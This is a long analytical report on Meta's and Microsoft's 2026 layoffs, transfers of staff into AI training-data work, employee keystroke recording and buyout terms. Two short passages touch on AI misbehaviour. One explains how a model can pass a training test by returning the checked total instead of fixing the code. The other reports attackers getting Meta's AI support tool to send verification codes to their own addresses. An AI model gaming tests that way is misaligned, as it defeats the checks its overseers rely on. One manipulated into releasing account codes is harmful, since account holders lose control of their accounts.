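In the week before the layoffs, Bosworth, the technology chief, told a staff meeting that "a tremendous number" of employees felt anxious about their futures. "It's all bad," he said. "I'm not going to try to sugarcoat that." The New York Times reported the remarks in a story that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026). On Monday, May 18, some employees took free snacks and laptop chargers from the offices in case they lost their jobs that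 week. Hundreds in New York planned to meet for drinks on Tuesday to "commiserate or celebrate, pick your poison".

Some employees wanted to leave, and being laid off was better than resigning because it came with severance pay. Adel Wu, a former employee, wrote that her friends at Meta were either "hoping to get laid off" or extremely anxious because they depended on the job, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*.

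Gale had told staff to work from home on Wednesday, May 20. The first emails went out in Singapore at 4 a.m. that day, or 1 p.m. on Tuesday in California. The American Bazaar reported that Meta sent the notices in three waves, each at 4 a.m. local time. If that held for California, headquarters staff got their emails 15 hours after the first ones in Singapore.

### Severance pay and the notice period

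In the US, Meta offered 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of continuous service, so someone with six years at the company would get 28 weeks. WARNTracker's *Get Meta/Facebook layoff data* lists a median wage of $220,335 in Meta's recent applications for H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers. At that salary, 28 weeks comes to about $119,000. The formula excludes stock awards, which are a large part of many Meta employees' pay.

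The American Bazaar reports that Meta also offered employees and their families 18 months of health coverage, three times what it had offered before. The $1.18 billion Meta recorded for severance is about $147,500 for each of 8,000 people, compared with around $100,000 each in 2022 and 2023. The longer health coverage probably accounts for some of the increase.

Most of these employees stopped working on May 20 but stayed on the payroll for at least two more months. *Meta lays off nearly 1,400 Seattle area employees* (Halverson and Boyanton, Seattle Times) gives July 22 as the official separation date in Washington state. The date was also July 22 in California, and it was August 20 in New York.

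The delay reduces what Meta could save in 2026. At $400,000 per employee, the saving after severance would fall from about $0.8 billion to about $0.2 billion if all 8,000 people left on July 22 instead of May 20. The saving would be closer to $0.8 billion if Meta's severance charge already includes pay for the notice period.

### Layoffs outside the US

Employees in other countries were due similar packages, though terms varied by country. In some places, Meta had to hold consultations before finalizing the cuts. In Italy, it planned to lay off 33 of its 116 employees, or 28%, nearly three times the company-wide rate. The number depended on a collective consultation with the authorities and trade unions, according to Williams (2026) in *What's happening to Meta, between mass layoffs (also in Italy)*.

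Williams also reports, citing *Wired*, that Meta attributed the Italian cuts to a reorganization linked to the introduction of AI. Gale's April memo hadn't mentioned AI. The Italian explanation doesn't make clear whether AI was replacing the workers or the cuts were helping to pay for AI.

### Zuckerberg's memo

Zuckerberg wrote to all staff the same day. He called AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and warned that "success isn't a given". He said it was always sad to say goodbye to people who had contributed to Meta and that he felt "the weight of that".

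Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*, thought the memo seemed detached compared with Zuckerberg's apology for the layoffs of November 2022, when he said, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." In 2022, though, Zuckerberg had hired for growth that didn't come. In 2026 revenue was growing 33% and he was cutting jobs as part of a plan, so it would have been odd to apologize for a mistake unless he thought the plan was one.

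The most important line for the remaining staff was Zuckerberg's statement that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". Reuters' *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he also admitted that Meta hadn't been as clear with staff as it wanted to be. Gale had earlier raised the possibility of more layoffs, and Zuckerberg had called off the November wave only the day before. Staff didn't yet know how large a second round his executives had considered.

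His wording left room for more cuts. "Do not expect" is weaker than a promise, and The American Bazaar noted that "company-wide" still allowed cuts in particular divisions, such as Reality Labs. Meta had already cut jobs that way in January and March.

Zuckerberg said employees liked being able to carry out their ideas "with less bureaucracy and management to navigate", and the job titles in Meta's legal notices suggest that the company did cut managers. He didn't write that AI had taken over anyone's work.

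### What the legal notices cover

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, as WARN Firehose's *Meta Layoffs* explains. A WARN notice gives the employer's name, the locations, the number of jobs and the date they end (Hoodline, 2026). Meta's notices in California and Washington also listed job titles, which Business Insider counted in June.

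| Place | Jobs in Meta's May layoffs | Date the jobs end | In Business Insider's count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3,270 | July 22 | Yes |
| Washington | 1,395 | July 22 | Yes |
| New York | 1,160 | August 20 | No |
| New Jersey | 74 | August 20 | No |
| Everywhere else | about 2,100 | Varies | No |

The New York total is the sum of three notices, for 417, 389 and 354 jobs, listed on LayoffTracker, a site that collects these notices. The other state figures come from WARNTracker, and the last row is a rounded total of 8,000 minus the rows above.

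Business Insider's count of 4,665 covers about 58% of the layoffs. It leaves out all jobs abroad and the New York office. The notices can also omit small groups of laid-off employees, because federal law requires notice only when an employer lays off at least 50 people at one site, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals.

A few people on the lists may have stayed at Meta. Gale wrote in the California notices that anyone who accepted another job at the company before the separation date would stay employed, according to the Miami Herald's *Meta to slash thousands more Bay Area jobs* (2026). The notices don't cover the 6,000 open roles or the 7,000 employees Meta was moving to AI work.

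A job title doesn't show why the job was cut. New York tries to find out by asking employers to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a layoff. It was the first state to do this, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box. The National Law Review says either AI wasn't contributing to mass layoffs in the state or companies weren't reporting it, so an unticked box from Meta would tell us very little about whether automation contributed to its layoffs.

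### Which jobs Meta cut

Managers were the largest group in Business Insider's count, reported in IBTimes UK's *Meta Layoffs Reveal Managers And Engineers Paid The Highest Price For AI*. The shares below are percentages of the 4,665 listed jobs.

| Job type | Jobs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | more than 1,400 | 30% |
| Software engineers | nearly 1,000 | 21% |
| Data scientists | 419 | 9% |
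| Product managers | 301 | 6% |
| Marketing | fewer than 100 | 2% at most |
| Sales | fewer than 50 | 1% at most |
| Other jobs | about 1,400 | 30% |

Almost half of the managers, nearly 700 people, were software engineering managers. The "other jobs" row is the total minus the other groups, which is accurate only if no job appears in two groups.

These shares would be more useful if we could compare them with each group's share of Meta's staff, but Meta reports only its total headcount. We can still check whether managers lost more than their share. Nearly every employee has one direct manager, so the average number of direct reports per manager is roughly the number of employees divided by the number of managers. If managers made up 30% of the staff, each would have had only 3.3 direct reports on average, which is implausibly few for a company of Meta's size.

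If the real average was eight, managers would have been 12.5% of the staff and about 2.4 times as likely as the average employee to lose their jobs. If it was six, they would have been 1.8 times as likely.

Some people with "manager" in their title don't manage anybody, though this is much less of a problem for software engineering managers. Meta cut nearly 700 of them along with 1,000 engineers. If it had cut evenly across teams of eight engineers and one manager, it would have cut about 125 managers.

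This was a change from 2023. WARNTracker's *Meta Apr 2023 Layoffs*, which compares California notices from several technology companies, found that layoffs seemed to affect ordinary staff much more heavily than managers. Zuckerberg had complained about "managers managing managers" in January 2023, according to TelecomLive's *As Meta's 8,000 layoffs hit middle managers hard*, but it was the 2026 layoffs that hit managers hardest.

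Software engineers may have been laid off at a lower rate than other staff. They made up 21% of the listed cuts but probably more than 21% of Meta's staff in California and Washington, where it has its headquarters and a large engineering hub. But the layoff figures may understate how many engineers left their old teams, because Meta had said that those who joined its new Applied AI and Engineering group would be safe from the cuts.

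The small number of sales jobs is harder to interpret. IBTimes UK suggests that Meta was protecting work close to its revenue. That is plausible, but Meta had cut sales staff earlier in the year, and many of its advertising salespeople probably work in New York or abroad, which the count doesn't cover.

### Which explanations fit the pattern

The pattern is poor evidence that AI was already doing the work. Meta reported its clearest gains from AI in coding, yet managers seem to have been hit much harder than engineers. Meta also had AI tools that wrote marketing copy, but marketing lost fewer than 100 of the listed jobs. AI could have made managers redundant indirectly, by leaving them fewer people and handoffs to manage, but then many engineers should have lost their jobs too, unless Meta moved them elsewhere.

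A plan to reorganize around small teams fits much better. Under the pod design, a unit head would be responsible for 30 to 50 people. A group of 800 employees needs 100 managers if each manager has eight reports, but only 20 if each has 40. Meta could therefore cut many managers without cutting any engineers, although some pod leaders would take over part of the managers' work. Shortly before the layoffs, Gale wrote that many department leaders had used "AI native design principles" in their new structures, The American Bazaar reports.

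The pods were to rely on agents that Meta was still developing, which supports the explanation that managers cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can remove layers of management without AI. Zuckerberg already wanted to do so in 2023, and AI may have given him a new reason.

The funding explanation also fits, but it would have fit several other patterns of layoffs about as well. Managers tend to be expensive, so a company looking for savings might start with them. Jason Schloetzer, a professor at Georgetown University's business school, told Business Insider that technology companies could no longer justify the large engineering teams they once kept. "The AI bill is coming due," he said. He thought AI had made large teams both less necessary and harder to afford, which combines the funding and replacement explanations.

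Some evidence from Washington state supports the over-hiring explanation. GeekWire reports that Meta cut about 20% of its roughly 7,000 Seattle-area employees, twice the company-wide rate. Halverson and Boyanton note that the Seattle hub had grown rapidly during the pandemic, when Meta was concentrating its virtual-reality work there, and had once reached 8,800 people. But the May cuts also covered teams working on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, advertising and infrastructure, so Meta's retreat from virtual reality can't fully explain them.

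### A lawsuit over how Meta chose people

Twenty-six of the employees sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, on July 13. They claim that Meta's layoff choices relied partly on AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, data on how much each person used AI tools, and performance rankings that algorithms helped produce (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, Associated Press).

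All 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received disability accommodations. About half had taken leave to have a baby or care for family. They argue that employees on leave can't build up the activity that such scores measure, which made them more likely to lose their jobs. Meta said the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a manager can make the final decision using a software-generated ranking. The claim about AI use is plausible because Meta had reportedly planned to consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews. If Meta favored heavy AI users in choosing whom to keep, that would suggest it was selecting people for the AI-based teams it wanted to build, but it wouldn't show that AI could do the work of those who left.

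## May and June 2026: Meta moves 7,000 employees into AI work

On Monday, May 18, two days before the layoffs, Gale told Meta's staff that 7,000 of them would move to new jobs in AI. Together with the 8,000 people to be laid off, they made up 19% of Meta's workforce. She wrote that the new structure would make the work "more rewarding", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

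For the team that loses someone, a transfer is about as bad as a layoff, but the employee stays on Meta's payroll. At $400,000 a year each, the 7,000 transferred employees cost $2.8 billion a year, not much less than the $3.2 billion Meta would save by laying off 8,000. Moving them was a large investment in AI that doesn't appear in the capital expenditure figures, though it wasn't new spending, since Meta already employed them.

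### The new AI units

Gale named four units that employees would join, according to HR Reporter. Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator would develop agents that could do tasks Meta's staff were doing. Central Analytics would measure productivity and supply analytics for developing the agents. Gale said details of the fourth unit, Enterprise Solutions, would come later. Some employees had already moved, and others would learn of their move on May 20, the day of the layoffs.

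Most of the 7,000 probably went to Applied AI Engineering (Applied AI), which Meta had set up in March to support the researchers at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head, Maher Saba, had been at Meta for 12 years and reported to Bosworth, the technology chief. Alexandr Wang, who led Meta Superintelligence Labs, had joined in 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI, which produces training data for AI models.

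Applied AI had around 2,000 employees at the time of the layoffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and roughly 6,500 a month later, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* (2026). It isn't clear whether Gale's 7,000 included the first 2,000. If it did, Applied AI received about 6,500 of the transfers and the other three units shared about 500. If it didn't, Applied AI received about 4,500 and the others about 2,500. Both estimates assume the unit hired few people from outside Meta.

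The Agent Transformation Accelerator was a new name for "AI for Work", a program to build agents for Meta's own use. In an April memo, Bosworth described a future in which employees direct and review the agents' work, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The main job of the engineers in Applied AI was to produce training data for the agents.

### Writing problems for AI models to solve

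Data labeling often means looking at an example and recording a judgment about it. Some of the work at Applied AI was like this. An engineer might create a website and mark whether the result was any good. But most tasks were more involved, according to Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* and interviewed people in the unit.

An engineer would usually think of a programming task for the AI and write automated tests to check the result. After packaging the task so that a model could attempt it, the engineer would read the code that several models wrote and give feedback on it.

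Suppose the task is to fix a shopping site that charges sales tax twice. The engineer writes a test that buys a $100 item and checks the total. The broken site and the test go into a container, a self-contained copy of the software that starts in the same state every time. A model can then try the task repeatedly, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed.

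A test can miss bad solutions, though. A model might pass this one by writing code that returns the total the test checks for, whatever the order. An engineer who reads the code would notice. A model can also learn from that kind of human judgment, a method AI researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes fails it. According to The State of AI, Applied AI was supposed to produce problems that Meta's models couldn't yet solve, so its engineers had to keep inventing new ones as the models improved.

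This may be why the work became so repetitive. Most of the engineers Orosz spoke to struggled to stay motivated, and an employee told *Wired*, "You have zero purpose in life all of a sudden." But one engineer told Orosz that varying the technologies made the work interesting, and that they expected more ordinary software engineering after the training phase.

### Why Meta used its own engineers

Orosz writes that outside firms offer programmers $100 or more an hour for similar work. An employee who costs $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $200 an hour, so Meta could probably have hired contractors for less.

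But the work requires good engineers. Someone who can't tell correct code from code that only looks correct will write poor tests and give the model bad feedback. Meta already employed thousands of people with the right skills and could move them within days. Zuckerberg defended using his staff as a source of data by telling them that AI models "learn by watching really smart people do things", according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

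Training data of this kind was also scarce. Jon Markman, a Forbes contributor cited by The Next Web, argued that every leading AI company was competing for it and that access to it was the real value of Meta's stake in Scale AI. Orosz reports industry rumors that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more on coding tasks and the software around them than on training runs. If that is roughly true, Meta couldn't expect to catch up just by buying more chips.

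Orosz thinks the plan came from Wang, because making staff produce training data is so close to what Scale AI does. That is plausible, but it is his inference. Saba reported to Bosworth, and Meta's email to managers described the new team as a high priority "directly from Mark".

The transfers are evidence against the explanation that AI was already doing the work of the people Meta laid off. If Meta's agents were already good enough, it would have had much less need to put thousands of engineers on training them. The size and suddenness of the move suggest that Meta thought its models were well behind, though it could have been improving tools that already worked, as AI companies do. The transfers fit better with the view that managers cut jobs because of what they expected AI to do later.

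### "The draft"

In May, Meta told managers by email that participation was not optional. Most people learned of their transfer from a surprise email and could either join the unit or leave the company, according to The State of AI. Employees called this "the draft" and themselves "draftees". Meta did not ask managers or individuals about their preferences, Orosz writes in *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave*.

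The forced transfers were a bigger shock at Meta than they would have been at most companies. For most of its history, Meta hired engineers without assigning them to a team. They spent six weeks in a "bootcamp", tried small tasks with several teams and then chose one. Later moves were easy, and engineers often initiated them. The choice of first team had already been fading since about 2024.

The draftees did keep their salaries, and Meta had said that people who joined Saba's team would be safe from the layoffs. With one in ten employees about to lose their jobs, some would probably have volunteered if Meta had asked.

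### How many engineers did other teams lose?

The 7,000 transfers came to 9% of Meta's workforce, but Orosz wrote in June that core product, infrastructure and security teams had lost 30–50% of their engineers to AI training. By September, in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, he put the loss at 20–30% for infrastructure and product teams, in addition to layoffs of about 10%.

Much of the gap between 9% and 20–30% comes from counting different groups of people. Orosz estimates that Meta had around 25,000 engineers and that 4,000 to 5,000 of the 6,500 people in the AI training unit were engineers. That would be 16–20% of Meta's engineers, about twice the rate for the whole workforce. If some kinds of engineering teams lost nobody, the rest must have lost more than 16–20%.

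The table shows how many engineers the affected teams must have had in total for each of his percentages to be right.

| Share of engineers who left for AI training | Engineers on the affected teams beforehand | Share of Meta's 25,000 engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000–25,000 | 80–100% |
| 30% | 13,300–16,700 | 53–67% |
| 50% | 8,000–10,000 | 32–40% |

The 20–30% estimate therefore fits the 7,000 if between half and all of Meta's engineers worked on the affected teams. That is easy to believe, since Meta mostly builds and runs its own apps. An average loss of 50% would mean that these teams had at most 40% of the engineers, which seems too few, though individual teams could have lost half.

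Orosz sometimes applies the 20–30% figure to all of Meta's software engineers, which is harder to accept. That would be 5,000 to 7,500 people. The top of that range exceeds the total number of transfers Gale announced, which also included product managers, and only the bottom fits Orosz's own count.

His figures come largely from conversations with engineers, and those on the worst-hit teams had the most reason to talk to him. I would treat 20% as a reasonable average and the higher figures as applying to particular teams.

 

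A team of ten that lost one person to the layoffs and two or three to AI training would have six or seven left. This matches Orosz's report that some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled with their workloads. Project OT's harshest scenarios, which also counted transfers, would have left a team of ten with four.

### What the transfers cost the teams

After 5,000 of 25,000 engineers leave, the other 20,000 have to produce 25% more to keep output the same. Li had reported a 30% gain in output per engineer since the start of 2025. That would be enough to make up for the departures, but Meta was presumably already using the gain to build more, and it was also laying off engineers.

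Orosz spoke to teams that had lost key people who understood their systems. Several infrastructure engineers told him that 30–50% of their colleagues had gone, in some cases the best ones. He writes that Instagram's trust and safety team lost about half its staff to layoffs and transfers to AI training.

On May 30, attackers took over Instagram accounts, including an old one belonging to the Obama White House. They got Meta's AI support tool to send verification codes to email addresses they controlled. Orosz, who had sources inside Meta, blames depleted security teams and code that was written by AI and reviewed only by AI, though he writes only that the change "looked like" one that no human had checked. A fully staffed team might have made the same mistake, but it would probably have noticed the attacks sooner. Meta seems to have learned of them from users' social media posts.

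In the UK, where Meta had to consult staff before laying them off, it canceled some of the planned layoffs when the consultation ended. Several infrastructure and security teams there kept all their engineers. Meta may have realized that it had left these teams too small.

Some of the employees Meta moved into AI work resigned. Orosz describes a senior engineer who disliked the new work so much that they were ready to take lower pay at Google. Meta responded with a large stock grant, Google raised its offer, and the engineer left anyway. Orosz talked to seven senior engineers to whom Meta had offered such grants, worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million over three years. Even the smallest grant would use up a year's savings from laying off one person.

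Meta made progress with its models. In August, Orosz noted that its Muse Spark ranked seventh in one comparison of AI models, ahead of Google's. He partly credited the reassignments, but it is hard to know how much the engineers' data contributed because Meta was also spending heavily on researchers and computing power.

### Recording how employees use their computers

Meta also collected training data from people who stayed in their old jobs. In the week of April 20, it told US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, also took occasional snapshots of their screens.

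The tracking was meant to teach AI models to use a computer as people do. The models struggled with tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*. An agent that can't reliably use a dropdown menu can't take over most office jobs, so this is further evidence that Meta's agents weren't ready a month before the layoffs. The tracking also gave employees good reason to think Meta wanted agents to do their work eventually.

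Employees couldn't opt out. Orosz asked what would happen when someone logged into a personal bank account or wrote a private email at work. Meta said it had safeguards and wouldn't use the data for performance reviews. The program had been running for at most a month by May 20, so it could have supplied little of the keystroke data at issue in the July lawsuit, although Meta may have had other records.

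More than 1,000 employees had signed a petition against the program by the time of the layoffs, and the total later passed 1,600. Some put up flyers in the offices. Mack Ward, a software engineer, urged colleagues to sign in an internal post, writing, "AI is a freight train, but the future is not a foregone conclusion." More than 2,000 people liked the post.

Meta made some concessions on June 2. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions. Recording remained on by default.

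On June 22, Meta paused the program. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters that everyone at the company had been able to access sensitive data from it. The data allegedly included private conversations, performance information, and tax and medical details, according to TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*, and some employees still saw the software running after the pause began. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and it wouldn't say how long the pause would last.

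The protests probably led to the June 2 changes, which came after weeks of complaints. They explain the pause less well, because Meta had kept the program going through two months of opposition and stopped it only when the data turned out to be exposed.

### Pods, managers and returns to former teams

Politis reports that by June at least 11 units at Meta, including engineering and research teams, had adopted the pod structure. It had spread since February, when the known pilot covered about 1,000 people in Reality Labs. But a unit could have a few dozen people or more than a thousand, so it is hard to tell how much of Meta was working this way.

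Meta was also already retreating from its plan for large teams. Project OT had planned for unit heads with 30 to 50 staff, and managers in Applied AI had around 50 each. In mid-June, Meta proposed a limit of about 20, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. At 20 staff per manager, a unit of 6,500 people needs 325 managers, compared with 130 at 50 each. Meta had just laid off more than 1,400 managers in California and Washington alone. By September, it was asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they wanted to lead teams again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026).

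Zuckerberg admitted in a mid-June memo that the changes had "caused distress" and that Meta had made mistakes. Around the same time, Meta said that engineers in Applied AI could apply for other jobs at the company. Their options were limited, because Meta had just closed 6,000 open roles and their old positions might no longer exist.

Later in June, Meta also eased the compulsory assignments, which a spokesperson said would give employees more flexibility. Executives eventually let some reassigned engineers return to their previous teams, according to Politis. It isn't clear how many returned or how Meta chose them, so the 20–30% losses may have been partly reversed on some teams but not on others.

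## May to July 2026: Microsoft's buyout terms, take-up and later layoffs

Microsoft offered the buyout to about 8,750 employees in the US. It posted the terms on an internal site on May 7, as Halverson reported in *Microsoft unveils details of buyout push, offers cash and healthcare*. Employees had until June 8 to accept, and the last day for those who did would be July 1, when Microsoft's new fiscal year began.

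### Who qualified and what they would get

An employee's age and years at Microsoft had to add up to at least 70. The offer was open only to employees up to level 67 on the company's internal scale, which is senior director. Munis reported that it also excluded staff on sales incentive plans, whose pay depends partly on what they sell.

Each year at the company adds two points to the total, one for age and one for service. Someone who joined at 22 would qualify at 46, after 24 years.

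The payment depended on rank as well as service. Employees at level 64 or below would get one week of base pay for every six months they had worked at Microsoft. Directors, at levels 65 to 67, would get two weeks for every six months. Payments ranged from 8 to 39 weeks of base pay, according to GeekWire, which saw an internal summary. The table shows what people would get if they had only just qualified.

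| Age on joining Microsoft | Age on qualifying | Years of service by then | Payment at level 64 or below | Payment at levels 65 to 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 24 | 39 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 39 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 40 | 55 | 15 | 30 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 60 | 65 | 5 | 10 weeks | 20 weeks |

A level 64 employee with 10 years' service would receive one week's pay for every six months worked, or 20 weeks' pay. On an assumed base salary of $180,000, that is about $69,000. A level 66 employee with 20 years' service would receive 80 weeks' pay at two weeks for every six months, but the cap limits the payment to 39 weeks. On an assumed salary of $240,000, the cap reduces the payment from about $369,000 to $180,000. Directors reach the cap after ten years, so this employee's later service does not increase the payment.

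Participants could also keep Microsoft's medical, dental and vision coverage for up to five years. Microsoft would pay for the first year, and participants would then pay COBRA rates, which are roughly the plan's full cost. COBRA, the federal law that lets people stay on a former employer's health plan, normally guarantees coverage for only 18 months after someone leaves a job.

The coverage could end sooner for people who reached 65 and qualified for Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. The level 64 employee in the example must be at least 60 to qualify for the buyout, so five years of coverage would last until Medicare began. The level 66 employee could be as young as 50 and would then need other insurance at 55, ten years before Medicare.

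Many Microsoft employees also hold stock awards that vest, or become theirs, in stages if they stay. Under the buyout, these awards would continue to vest for six months after an employee left, or for 12 months if the employee had served 24 years. Long-serving employees who met further age and service thresholds could keep all their eligible awards on the original schedule, so they would lose little or none of the stock they had already been promised.

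### How the offer compared with a layoff

The buyout probably did not pay much more cash than Microsoft's standard US layoff package, which includes at least eight weeks' pay, continued stock vesting, health care and career services (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*). *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the minimum payment is the same in both and that pay in the standard package also depends on tenure and level. The long health coverage was probably the buyout's main advantage.

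An employee who expected to be laid off in the next round therefore had little financial reason to take the buyout, unless they needed the insurance. If they waited, they might keep their job, and if they were laid off, they would still get severance pay.

The word "retirement" was somewhat misleading, since GeekWire found no apparent restriction on what people could do after leaving. Halverson notes that Microsoft had stopped using noncompete clauses for most US employees in 2022. A 46-year-old could take nine months' pay in July and start work at another company the same month.

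### Why Microsoft combined age with service

Adding age to years of service mostly selects people who are both experienced and fairly close to retirement. A rule based only on service would have included a 40-year-old engineer with 18 years at Microsoft, who might have another 20 productive years ahead, and one based only on age would have included a 60-year-old hired the year before. Employees who qualify under the combined rule also tend to earn more, so each departure saves more.

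Microsoft may also have had a legal motive. Barth (2026), in *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy*, suggests that the formula let Microsoft reach long-serving, higher-paid staff while possibly lowering its risk of an age discrimination claim. She cites a lawsuit alleging that in Meta's 2025 layoffs, workers over 50 were 2.5 times as likely to lose their jobs as those under 40 because Meta used salary in choosing whom to cut.

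The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, but the Supreme Court decided in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) that it doesn't stop an employer from treating older workers better than younger ones. An employee whom Microsoft excluded for being too young would therefore have no claim under the act, which also specifically permits voluntary early retirement incentives that are consistent with its purposes. This is a better explanation of why Microsoft's formula is lawful than Barth's, which is that such formulas don't use age as a direct criterion. That is hard to accept when age is one of the two numbers in the sum.

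Employees must be free to refuse a buyout offer like Microsoft's. If a manager told a 58-year-old to take the money or be fired, the employee could argue that the company had forced them out because of their age.

The law is stricter about what a company asks for in return. Employers often pay severance only if the employee signs a waiver, a promise not to sue. The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 requires a waiver of age discrimination claims to be in plain language and mention those claims specifically. The employer must also offer something the employee wasn't already owed and advise them in writing to consult a lawyer.

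The requirements are stricter when an employer makes an exit offer to a group. Employees get 45 days to consider the waiver and seven days to change their minds after signing. The employer must also explain who is eligible, disclose the job titles and ages of eligible employees, and disclose the ages of ineligible employees in the same jobs. If it gets any of this wrong, an employee can usually keep the money and still sue for age discrimination.

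Microsoft gave its staff about 30 days, which would be too short if they had to sign such a waiver by June 8. It could have met the requirement by letting them accept the offer in June and sign the waiver later, since May 7 to July 1 is 55 days. Neither Halverson nor GeekWire mentions a waiver, so Microsoft may not have asked for one.

Microsoft probably excluded sales staff for a more practical reason. It signs more multi-year contracts from April to June than in any other quarter, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual filing with US regulators. During their busiest season, salespeople would have been considering whether to quit.

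### Who was likely to accept

The offer was most attractive to people who were about to leave anyway. If the level 66 employee had planned to retire at the end of 2026, accepting would mean giving up six months' salary and receiving nine. Microsoft would lose money on the base pay, because without the buyout it would have paid this person only until December.

The company gains more when an employee who would have stayed for years leaves, but those employees give up the most by going. Some would accept only if they had another job lined up. Moran, the employment lawyer, pointed out that people can use the waiting period to look for one. Critics cited by GeekWire warned that Microsoft could lose engineers who had built systems it still depended on.

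Some employees and human resources professionals said online that the offer was more humane than layoffs. Others who qualified in their late 40s disliked being told they were ready for retirement.

### How many people left

In July, Coleman told staff in *The latest in our company transformation* that more than 30% of eligible employees had accepted, which is more than 2,625 of the 8,750. In *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, Millward (2026) puts the number at around 3,000, which would be just over a third.

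The 8,750 figure is approximate, so a reasonable estimate is that 2,500 to 3,000 people left, or a little over 1% of Microsoft's workforce worldwide.

That was a high rate for a buyout at a technology company. When Microsoft made a broader offer in October, a spokesperson told Herrera that 3–5% of staff had accepted similar programs at other major technology companies. The April rate was probably so much higher because the formula selected people who were likely to be thinking about retirement.

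Microsoft had 223,000 employees on June 30, 5,000 fewer than a year earlier. The people taking the buyout were due to leave on July 1, so unless some left early, none of that drop came from the buyout.

### What the buyout cost

Hood, the finance chief, had told investors in April to expect a one-time charge of about $900 million. GeekWire noted that Microsoft didn't disclose how many people it had assumed would accept for that estimate. Companies record the cost of a voluntary program when employees accept, so the charge counted toward the quarter that ended on June 30, even though people left the next day.

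Microsoft expected about $350 million of the charge to fall under the direct costs of its products and services, and $550 million under research, sales and administration. The direct-cost share, 39%, is close to the 40% of Microsoft's employees who worked in operations, the staff who mostly belong under direct costs. The comparison is rough, because the headcount is worldwide and pay differs between jobs, but it suggests that Microsoft expected people to leave in similar proportions across the company. That would be surprising if it had designed the buyout to remove jobs that AI could do.

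The program cost less than $900 million, but Microsoft didn't say how much less. Microsoft (2026) referred only to "lower-than-expected expenses" for the program when it announced its results on July 29. Hood used the same words on Microsoft's (2026) call with investors that day.

The amount can't be calculated from Microsoft's earnings figures either, because they combine the saving on the buyout with other items. Microsoft said three unusual items together added $0.27 to its earnings per share, or about $2.0 billion after tax. They were a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in the AI company Anthropic, the saving on the buyout, and severance and write-downs at Xbox, its video game business. If Microsoft paid its usual 19% tax rate on the Anthropic gain, that gain was worth $2.6 billion after tax. The Xbox costs must then have exceeded the saving on the buyout by about $0.6 billion after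 tax.

As a rough estimate, if 2,700 people left and each cost Microsoft $200,000 in pay, insurance and stock, the total would be $540 million. At the same cost per person, the $900 million forecast would have covered 4,500 people, about half of those eligible, so Microsoft may have expected many more people to accept. It could also have expected the people who accepted to be more senior, but $900 million shared among 2,700 would be $333,000 each, nearly twice the largest cash payment in the examples above.

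If each employee costs Microsoft $400,000 a year in total, 2,700 departures would save it about $1.1 billion a year. That would repay even the full $900 million within a year, provided Microsoft didn't refill the jobs and most of the people wouldn't have left soon anyway. The annual saving is only about 0.6% of the $190 billion in capital expenditure that Hood had forecast for 2026.

### The layoffs of July 6

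On July 6, five days after employees who took the buyout left, Coleman announced that Microsoft was cutting around 4,800 roles, or 2.1% of its global workforce. Most were in Xbox and the Commercial organization, which sells to businesses and helps them use Microsoft's products.

Xbox lost 1,600 jobs that day, a third of the total. These figures don't support the claim in Windows Central's *AI is changing how work gets done* that the "vast majority" of the cuts were in gaming. Xbox expected to cut another 1,600 jobs over the fiscal year, on top of the 4,800 total, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft cutting 4,800 jobs* (2026). Microsoft was also moving four game studios to new management.

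That leaves at most 3,200 jobs in Commercial. Microsoft didn't say how many of them were in sales, though Business Insider had reported beforehand that the cuts would include sales and consulting staff. Some people who couldn't volunteer in May may therefore have lost their jobs in July.

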